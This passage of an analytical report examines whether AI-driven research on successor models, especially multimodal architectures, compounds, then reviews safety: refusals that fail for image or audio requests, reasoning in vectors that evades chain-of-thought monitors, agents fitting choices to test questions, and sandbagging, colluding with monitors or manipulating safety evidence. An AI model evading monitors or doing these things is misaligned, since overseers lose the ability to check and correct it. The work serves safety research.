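If recorded talks take up 2% of the cycle and the system now gets through them ten times as fast, the cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.98 + 0.002) = 1.018, or less than 2%. A speech recogniser would have provided most of that gain anyway. In Yu and colleagues' search for traffic controllers, training and testing took over 97% of the time. With that split, even finishing everything else instantly would speed up the cycle by only about 3%.

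Being able to hear would help the system more if its successor is supposed to speak or understand films, because it could then notice a clipped recording, a wrong speaker or a soundtrack out of step with the picture. If preparing data and examining mistakes took 20% of the design cycle and became four times as fast, the cycle would speed up by about 18%. This feedback would mostly help the system work on sound, where it has just made its biggest improvement. It is unclear whether the system could keep finding such gains over many rounds.

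Adding image input to a text-only system would probably help more, because the system could then check its own plots. It would mainly draw fewer wrong conclusions, rather than complete each step faster. If the results from Gandhi and colleagues carried over to AI research, a system that solved seven or eight tasks in ten instead of five would produce 40% to 60% more correct results from the same number of attempts. But the leading models already accept images, so they may already have this benefit, and sound or video would have to help them in some other way.

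## When successive gains grow and when they shrink

Suppose a new modality did make a system somewhat better at research. According to the compounding premise, later gains would then come faster. Each improvement adds to the system's research ability but also uses up one of the easier improvements, so the premise holds only if the first effect is larger. Economists who study innovation have a simple model of this that needs little change to fit AI.

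### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant that sets the time scale. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast. The result is less than double because researchers duplicate one another's work and queue for the same machines. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become. If β = 0.4, then after each doubling of efficiency, the same effort produces only 2^(−0.4) = 0.76 times the previous growth rate.

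As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, E rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting E = A into the equation gives

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

With the numbers above, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 × 0.76 = 1.15, so progress speeds up. It slows down if λ is smaller than β. If they are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate, which could still be very fast.

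Small differences between λ and β matter a lot over time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 20.2 years |

Taken literally, the first row leads to infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. No real process would do that, so the exponents would have to change at some point, and the model can't predict when. In the last row, progress slows but doesn't stop.

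The most important step for multimodal systems is setting E = A, which assumes that every gain in efficiency is equally useful for research. If effort rises only as A^e, progress speeds up only when e · λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, e has to be above two thirds. If a system gets better at editing films but no better at research, e is near zero for that improvement.

### Counting in rounds

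Developers release models one at a time, so we can also measure progress in rounds. Ten rounds that each improve a system by 10% multiply its ability by 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59. If the first gain is 10% and each later one is 0.7 times the last (7%, 4.9% and so on), ten rounds multiply ability by 1.37, and the multiple never passes about 1.38, however many rounds follow. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the last, ten rounds multiply ability by 4.36.

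These paths are hard to tell apart early on. After three rounds the totals are 1.33 for steady gains, 1.23 for shrinking ones and 1.37 for growing ones. The gap between steady and growing gains is about 3%, and many of the tests described in earlier sections could not reliably detect a difference that small. A company could be two or three generations into the process without knowing whether progress will stall or accelerate.

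As gains shrink, they also take more testing to detect. The random error of a test falls with the square root of the number of questions or repeated runs, so an agent needs four times as many to detect a gain half as large. If each gain is 0.7 times the last, the amount of testing needed roughly doubles every round (1 / 0.7² = 2.04). The tenth round needs about 600 times as much testing as the first.

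An agent that doesn't pay for the extra testing will make more mistakes. Suppose half its proposed changes improve the model by 1% and half make it 1% worse, and the agent judges each one correctly with probability q. If it keeps only the changes it believes are good, the average gain per proposal is

½ · q · 1% − ½ · (1 − q) · 1% = (q − ½) · 1%

At q = 0.9 this is 0.4%, and at q = 0.6 it is 0.1%. As real gains shrink and the noise stays the same, q falls towards 0.5, the point at which the agent is only guessing. In MMPostTrainBench, progress was uneven from round to round and agents often passed over their best candidates, as one would expect if q were low.

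### What a better architecture can speed up

If designing the architecture takes a tenth of the research cycle, making that step instant speeds up the whole cycle by a factor of only 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11, according to the formula in the previous section. This gain is available only once, because a successor that is even better at design would have no design time left to save.

A better architecture can be worth much more than a faster way of designing one, because it may reduce the time and compute needed for all later work. Suppose design takes a tenth of the cycle, training and testing take the rest, and a new architecture halves the time each trial takes. The cycle then becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.45) = 1.82 times as fast, and another halving would speed it up again. This is probably the best argument that architecture could drive compounding, but it depends on the architecture needing less compute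 to run, not on what kinds of data it handles.

Adding a modality tends to slow the improvement cycle. If trials take up 90% of the cycle, and sound and video made each trial 50% longer, the cycle would run at 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 0.69 times its old speed. Developers could keep most trials to text, but then they wouldn't find out how their designs handle video.

### Whether thinking can make up for a shortage of chips

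Experts disagree about where automated research leads. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the question in July 2025. In the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers expect full automation and perhaps a rapid acceleration, while others see AI's role in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

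Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress could accelerate if AI systems did all the work of AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. In the model above, r = λ / β, so progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. Based on the available estimates, they consider it plausible that r exceeds 1. Those estimates come from periods when human researchers did the work and computing power was also growing quickly, so it is hard to know whether r would be the same with AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips.

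The usual reply is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A formula that economists use for two inputs makes the disagreement more exact:

E = [½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of thinking, K is the computing power for experiments, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. L and K both start at 1. The table shows research effort as L grows and K stays at 1.

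| How well thinking replaces experiments | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the bottom row, a million AI researchers working with the old supply of chips can't double the research effort. Growth then slows for any β above zero. The limit is less severe in the middle row, where E rises only as the square root of A, so e is 0.5. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this still turns acceleration into slowdown.

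People who expect acceleration can reasonably reply that effective K can grow even if the number of chips does not. If better software halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that standard. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop bad ones sooner. Ning and colleagues' agents found far more improvements when they could read a log of earlier trials, so better use of past results can replace some computing power.

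But this answer assumes that experiments on models of the old size remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the newest models, each experiment grows with the models, and more efficient training doesn't let them run more experiments. The evidence from agents that design architectures is mixed. Most designs kept some advantage at larger sizes, but their rankings often changed. The number of successful designs ASI-ARCH found rose roughly in line with the computing power it had used, which suggests that its rate of progress depended on how many experiments it could run.

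Training time sets another limit. If the final run for a new model takes three months, a company can complete at most four successive generations a year, however fast its AI works. Eth and Davidson expect the length of training runs and the shortage of computing power to slow the process but not necessarily to prevent an explosion. An AI can improve itself between full training runs by changing its software or training further from existing weights. A new architecture is less suited to this, since it usually includes untrained weights.

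Multimodal architecture research probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because its trials usually take far more computing power than trials of small text models. Ma and Narayanan's experiment on paired digits also suggests that some multimodal abilities appear only after a threshold amount of data, and no amount of thinking about a trial that stopped too early would reveal them.

### How much past progress came from architecture

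The history of the field gives some idea of how much new designs can gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations one at a time from small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations, which they assessed from published work, added another factor of less than 10, for a combined factor of less than 100.

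They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced in language modelling, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, while many other innovations helped by about the same factor at every size. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it due to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Because such gains multiply, it is fairest to count doublings, and they explain 12.8 of the 14.4 doublings in a factor of 22,000. The result depends on extending a trend well beyond the models they trained, so the exact figure is uncertain.

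This supports the idea that architecture matters but weakens the case that its gains compound. Most of the explained gain came from a single change, published in 2017, which gives little evidence about whether the next gain will be larger or smaller than the last. The growth model's smooth curve may describe routine progress reasonably well, but not a process in which one idea outweighs hundreds of others.

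Small trials can also miss gains that grow with scale. Suppose a new design only equals the old one in a small trial, but its advantage grows with the fourth root of computing power. With 10,000 times as much computing power, it would be 10 times as efficient as the old one. An agent that ranked designs by the small trial would rank the two equally and might well discard its most valuable design. To avoid this, the agent would have to train each promising design at several sizes and compare the slopes, as Pepe and colleagues did for a few finalists, but that takes more computing power.

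Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay with data on the company's own use of AI, interprets the same history more hopefully. It lists the transformer and mixture-of-experts models among the few ideas that changed the field, and says such ideas arrive years apart. Between them, progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI now does well. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, routine algorithmic improvements contributed by far the smaller part of the efficiency gain, so automating them would speed up the less productive kind of algorithmic research. In Anthropic's favour, the transformer's advantage appeared only as people scaled it up, and much of that scaling was routine engineering.

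All of these gains are in efficiency at modelling text. An architecture that let a model understand video would not show up in such a measure unless it also made the model better at text.

### Which parts of research AI already does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

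A fourfold gain in what people produce need not make AI progress four times as fast. If people's work took up 30% of the research cycle and waiting for training runs took up the other 70%, the gain would make the whole cycle only 1 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 4) = 1.29 times as fast. The shares are invented, but they illustrate how staff can feel that AI has transformed their work while models improve only a little faster.

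One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring whether each generation is better at making improvements than the last. With every release, the company gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, and a leading laboratory's own training code leaves far less.

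The test compares generations on the same task, which few others do, and the newer models are clearly much better at it. But it can't establish that the gains compound. Every model starts from the same slow program, so none builds on its predecessor's work, and people's ideas and larger training runs also helped improve each Claude over the last. The test also rewards making a given training program run faster, which is a different skill from finding a better network to train.

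In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the percentage closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model with correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed all the experiments. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

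### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic identifies choosing goals as the main gap between current models and one that could design its successor. The company tried to measure a narrower version of this skill using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposals 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

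The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments at which people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would win 42% of the time overall. Such a model would be useful as a second opinion, but leaving the decision to the researcher would still be better. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which architecture to work on for a year.

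The company argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because people could focus on the few per cent of the work that sets direction while Claude does the rest. But if people still have to do 5% of the work at their old speed, the whole process can run at most 1 / 0.05 = 20 times as fast. That would transform the field, but gains could keep growing only if the human share kept shrinking.

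Anthropic has already run into such a limit with human review, which became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, and the company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Employees also have far more ideas than they can pursue, so a system that mainly supplies more ideas, including ideas for architectures, would add to the backlog.

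Judging results may be an even harder limit than choosing goals. One interviewee told Der Spiegel (2026) that an AI may halt after the first loop if it can't tell whether its results are good or bad. In the calculation above, this corresponds to q close to a half. Timing a piece of code shows whether it runs faster, but there is no such simple test for a multimodal model. Hugging Face's agent ran into this problem when a faulty grading program hid one of its improvements.

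### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

The most direct statement on overall speed is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which finds no significant end-to-end acceleration in AI-run research and says that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reports that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

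In the growth model, a steady rate of progress despite a rising contribution from AI has two possible explanations. The AI may have added little effective effort because people and chips still limited progress, or it may have added a good deal but the problems became harder and offset it. A single index of capability can't distinguish these explanations, but they lead to different forecasts, since automating the remaining human steps would help greatly in the first case and much less in the second.

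Spending figures have the same ambiguity. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of the AI used by the company's median researcher. The cost rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that effort is rising fast, but it doesn't measure what the research produces.

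Less than two months after Google's report, the head of its AI laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a quite different impression. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is a much weaker condition than Good had in mind, and Google's October findings would largely meet it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

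The situation may have changed over those weeks, or the two statements may describe different things. AI can be a major factor in steady progress if easier sources of progress have run out, and a faster release schedule can mean smaller improvements in each release. An interview is weaker evidence than an index a company tracks over time, so the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures.

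Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months previously. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks in March 2024 that take people about four minutes. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. These examples don't show a speed-up, but three models are too few to establish a slowdown. Spending on AI also grew enormously over the period, so even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI had caused it.

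### Carrying gains into harder rounds

For gains to compound, an improvement that a system makes on today's problem has to help with tomorrow's, which will usually be harder and somewhat different. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested this with games. Three kinds of agent played a game, received feedback and revised their own notes, tools or code, while the language model inside them stayed fixed. The measure was the share of the remaining gap that the revisions closed:

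gain = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score)

Each of the three methods learned on each of six games, giving 18 cases. The revised agents improved in 16 of these cases on new levels of the same difficulty and in 14 on harder levels. On a different game that called for the same main skill, they improved in only nine cases, got worse in seven, and stayed the same in two.

The direction of transfer also mattered. All three methods improved at a minesweeping game after learning on another reasoning game, but learning on the minesweeping game made them worse at the other one. One agent did better at a farming game after learning on a combat game than after learning on the farming game itself. In two of the games, the evaluation used only five fixed tasks, so individual results are noisy, but the overall decline from 16 to nine is hard to explain by noise alone.

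In the growth model, a gain that doesn't transfer has a low e. It raises a score without adding to the effort available for the next round. Further training or a new architecture might transfer better than revised notes, since either changes the model itself, but the side effects in MMPostTrainBench give little reason to assume so.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey, similarly concludes that the wider literature shows systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The literature does not establish that self-improvement is unrestricted or reliably accelerates. The survey identifies feedback quality, interactions between updates and independent validation as the central constraints. Interactions matter especially for architecture because changing one layer alters the input to every later layer, so two changes that each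 help on their own may do harm together.

### A laptop model with an AI-searched architecture

Hardly any of this evidence from laboratories and benchmarks concerns architecture, and none of it isolates the effect of adding a modality. Anthropic's results are about code, experiments and research decisions, and SelfImprove-Bench leaves the model unchanged. Google's finding covers its AI research as a whole. Google builds models for many modalities, so its agents may well have worked on multimodal designs, but we can't tell from an overall rate of progress what those designs contributed.

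Flint, a coding model that the company Recursive released in October 2026, is the exception on architecture. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and AI agents built it from scratch in under four months. Recursive's research system, the Eureka Machine, helped with the data, the training recipe, the infrastructure and the software that runs the finished model. The system proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

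The system started from a mixture-of-experts architecture with 35 billion weights that used 3 billion for each token. It tried different widths and arrangements of experts and arrived at 40 billion weights with 2.5 billion in use, which Recursive projected would give the best combination of speed and coding ability among the configurations tested. Flint therefore stores 14% more weights than the starting design but uses 17% fewer for each token. Speed on a laptop depends largely on how many weights the chip has to read for each token, so this change alone might make the model about 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 times as fast.

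Other changes probably mattered more for speed. After training, the Eureka Machine found a way to store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the amount of data to be read to about a quarter. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original. The system then wrote specialised low-level code for particular chips. Recursive reports that Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models and generates more than 125 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro. It also leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion weights on agentic coding tests.

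Flint is better evidence for the design premise than most of the small-scale searches, because the chosen architecture went into a full-sized product that people can download. In the architecture, though, the agents only adjusted the proportions of a design that people had invented, as in neural architecture search. Flint also doesn't yet demonstrate a self-improving loop. Recursive says it aims for a research process that improves with each model it produces, and it calls Flint a starting point. The company also advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones and warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger commercial models, so Flint would be a weak candidate to take over the research that produced it. To test for compounding, Recursive would have to put what it gained from Flint into the Eureka Machine, build another model with the same budget, and see whether the second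 improvement was larger than the first.

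## Whether safety training and oversight carry over

A system that builds its own successor has to preserve safety training and oversight as well as skills. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and they monitor what models do. An extension can weaken the refusals or the monitoring even while every capability score goes up.

### Refusals learned from text

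Whether a language model refuses a request depends on the vectors it computes from it. A photograph's vectors need not match those of any word, and captioning trains the connector only to help the model describe the picture. A model that refuses a written request may therefore comply when the same request comes as a picture or a recording. The risk depends on how developers add the modality.

| Method | Text-only requests | Requests with images or sound |
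|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new connector | Same behaviour as before | Refusals may not carry over |
| Language model trained along with the connector | Refusals may weaken through forgetting | Depends on the safety examples in the new training data |
| New model trained from random weights | Developers must repeat all the safety training | The same |

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tests models that take in text, images and sound. It has 23,328 cases in 24 forms. Some forms use one modality, some combine two, and others require picture and sound together. The forms are parallel, so the benchmark can measure whether a model is equally safe in all of them. With an average of 972 cases per form, it can detect fairly small losses in safety. The difference between refusing 99% in one form and 97% in another would be about three times the standard error.

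A model needs to refuse harmful requests consistently across forms because a malicious user can choose the form a request takes. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in 23 forms and 60% in the last one. Anyone who finds the weak form succeeds 40% of the time, even though the average refusal rate is 97.4%. Every new modality adds forms, so it can create a weak one without changing how the model behaves in the old ones.

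The benchmark's team also compared repairs and found that three methods that change how the software runs the model, without changing the weights, were generally less effective than further training on safety examples with images and text. The team found two safety datasets of that kind, two with text only, and none of any other type. So a developer adding sound in 2025 would probably have had to make the safety data first, and an agent adding an unusual sensor would face the same problem. An agent scored only on capability would have no reason to use any of its budget to make that data.

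Another repair is a separate guard model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard that reasons about text, images, video or audio before judging whether the content is safe. The 7-billion-parameter version had the best overall results in all four modalities, and the 3-billion-parameter version could match or beat much larger general models. Extending the base model doesn't change a separate guard, so an operator could keep the same one for several rounds. In the example above, a guard that caught 90% of the successful attacks would cut the success rate from 40% to 4%, if the guard and the model made their mistakes independently. However, the OmniGuard comparisons tested one modality at a time, so they didn't cover content that is harmful only when picture and sound are combined.

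Some ways of training a connector might carry refusals over without extra safety data. Shao and colleagues trained the connectors in AzeroS until a recording produced the same response as its transcript. If the training data included requests that the language model refuses, the connectors should learn to trigger those refusals too. This is only a prediction, but an agent could easily test it with recordings of such requests.

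### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

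The opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning comes partly from the transformer's architecture. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a result from a high layer can reach a lower layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A 32-layer model can therefore do at most 32 layers of consecutive computation between tokens. To solve a problem that needs more, the model must write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. The text may still be incomplete or misleading, but long reasoning is hard to do without leaving any trace. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitoring plausibly depends on this property, especially for difficult problems.

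Some newer designs remove this limit by feeding the model's internal vectors back in as input, without turning them into words. A hundred such loops through 32 layers would give 3,200 layers of computation without producing any text for people to read. These designs are attractive because vectors can carry information more efficiently than words. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits. A model would use only part of that capacity, but people have no dictionary for translating any of it into words.

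A multimodal architecture could open the same route by accident. A network that produces an image by removing noise processes its own output again at each step, so 25 steps through 32 layers amount to 800 consecutive layers of computation on continuous vectors. The network presumably uses this computation to improve the picture, and it is unclear whether training would ever teach it to do other reasoning there. But a model that sketched a diagram to solve a problem would do part of its reasoning in a form that a text monitor can't read. People could look at the finished sketch, though the vectors behind it might contain more than it shows.

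Speech output has a milder version of this problem. The spoken answers from Speech-Omni-Lite did not always match the language model's text, so a monitor that reads only the text is not checking exactly what the user hears.

Developers could avoid designs whose reasoning is unreadable. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else equal, they prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability, the study of what a model's internal vectors represent, can provide similar insight. An architecture search could enforce this automatically. ASI-ARCH already rejected designs that let a model use later tokens, and a similar check could reject designs that allow too many layers of computation between written tokens. Without such a check, a search that scored only accuracy and cost would select unreadable reasoning whenever it scored better. The recommendation is also weak because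 it applies only when all else is equal, and developers would adopt an unreadable design precisely when it was cheaper or more capable.

The other reply is that interpretability could replace reading a model's reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a model that reasons in vectors and has a backdoor (a deliberately planted flaw). A probe of its vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. That is encouraging, but a planted flaw is easier to find than one nobody knows about. A new architecture would also have different internal vectors, so researchers would probably have to build and test new probes for every redesign. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Researchers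 would then have to show that the translation was accurate.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compares written and vector reasoning in models that rely on hints at different rates. Varying the rate matters because a monitor that works well when misbehaviour is common may be nearly useless when it is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cases in which a model relies on a hint and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. About 95% of its alarms are correct if the model relies on the hint half the time, but only about 15% are correct if it does so 1% of the time.

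Reasoning can also become harder to monitor in a model that produces only text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* used 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But the company's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports decreases on its standard monitorability tests. Researchers also said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, although the company is investing in other methods. Interpretability is therefore not yet a dependable substitute, and switching to unreadable reasoning now would mean giving up an imperfect but working method.

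### Keeping the tests out of the designer's reach

The seed improver in *Recursive self-improvement* starts with human-written tests and can add its own as it develops new abilities. This makes sense because tests for a model that can't hear won't cover hearing. The danger is that the improver's tests become the only ones anyone runs.

An extension could damage a model's safeguards without anyone noticing, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose it damages three of the model's 20 other abilities and safeguards. An outside evaluator who tests five of the 20 at random will miss all three 40% of the time, and testing ten reduces that to 11%. An agent that tests only what it was working on could miss all three every time. Damage of this kind was common in MMPostTrainBench, where an audit also flagged some runs for suspected violations.

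Hugging Face's agent could not edit the scoring code, but it could still fit its choices to questions it had read, so protecting the grading program is not enough to keep a test independent. For safety tests, people would also need to choose the questions before the search begins, store them where the agent has no access, and run them only on the final candidates. The agent should still be able to report mistakes in the grading, as Hugging Face's agent did, but a person should decide whether to change the test.

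The case for separation is stronger if the designer might deceive people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems in wide use inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. The policy recommends treating much of the key evidence as possibly suspect once AI can automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as related risks for further study. A model that sandbags performs differently on safety tests than in real use. A model could undermine safeguards by, for example, colluding with the models that monitor it.

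### What triggers a new evaluation

The large companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for AI-run research and describe what the company should do when a model reaches them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the only one of the three below that names modality as a factor in deciding whether to reassess a model.

| Framework | Thresholds for AI-run research | New modality or architecture |
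|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates; at a higher level, it can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at similar cost | Considers modality, along with size, origin and benchmark scores; does not name architecture |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the rate of progress | No separate trigger; depends on capability and risk |
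| OpenAI, version 2 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Names neither, but "significant new features" can require new tests |

Under Google's rules, two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Adding hearing by attaching a connector to a frozen model would therefore create a new version, which gets a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. A frontier model with a new architecture and all-new weights would normally need a full assessment before its first external release. The lighter check thus applies to the kind of extension that takes less training, which an agent could make far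 more often.

Release rules also matter less for a system that works on its successor inside the company. When a model reaches one of Google's research thresholds, Google requires deployment safeguards for external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development. OpenAI is stricter at its Critical level, where it commits to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Its regular risk reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

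The thresholds leave room for much AI-run research. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that its speed threshold is not met if AI contributes enormously but overall progress does not speed up. A company in that position could hand most of its architecture research to AI without reaching the threshold, unless the AI could replace the whole research staff. Google reported a similar position in October. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold would come too late. At five times the normal speed, seven months would bring almost three years of progress.

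Outside checks are limited too. The same critique notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card had no external evaluators for self-improvement, the only tracked category without any. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's update, considers the update an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement. Anthropic requires external review when a risk report covers a model past its research threshold and omits important information. Reviewers may publish their criticisms but not confidential details such as the model's architecture, so the public might never learn that an AI had designed it.

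OpenAI's rules are likely to change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. With a fixed number of chips, that would mean roughly a sixth fewer trials, so a company racing to improve its models would be tempted to monitor less.

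### Approving each training run

*Recursive self-improvement* warned that an AI able to quickly change its own code and architecture might advance beyond human understanding or control. The warning was about self-modification in general, not multimodal architectures. A new modality adds little to this risk by itself, since being able to hear, for example, gives a model no power over its developers. The warning is more convincing when the new architecture hides the model's reasoning, or when the new input bypasses its safety training and only the designer has tested it.

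The main counterargument is that an AI can't train a large successor unless people give it the chips. Full training runs are slow and expensive enough for a company to examine each one before it starts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. These limits are a real obstacle to runaway self-improvement, and no published system has got around them to build a large successor.

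If the AI designed the architecture, chose the tests and wrote the summary, a person who approves the run may be checking very little, because the approval depends on evidence the AI produced. It is also not certain that people will keep a role in the process. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* names building an automated AI researcher as a goal, together with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

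Approval also works less well for cheap extensions than for full training runs. Attaching an encoder can cost as little as it did for Arana and colleagues, so an agent with a modest computing budget could do it many times a week. OpenAI's proposal, as worded, would not cover training a connector to predict captions, because that doesn't involve reinforcement learning. Requiring independent safety tests whenever a frontier model gains a new kind of input or output, regardless of the training cost, would cover these extensions.
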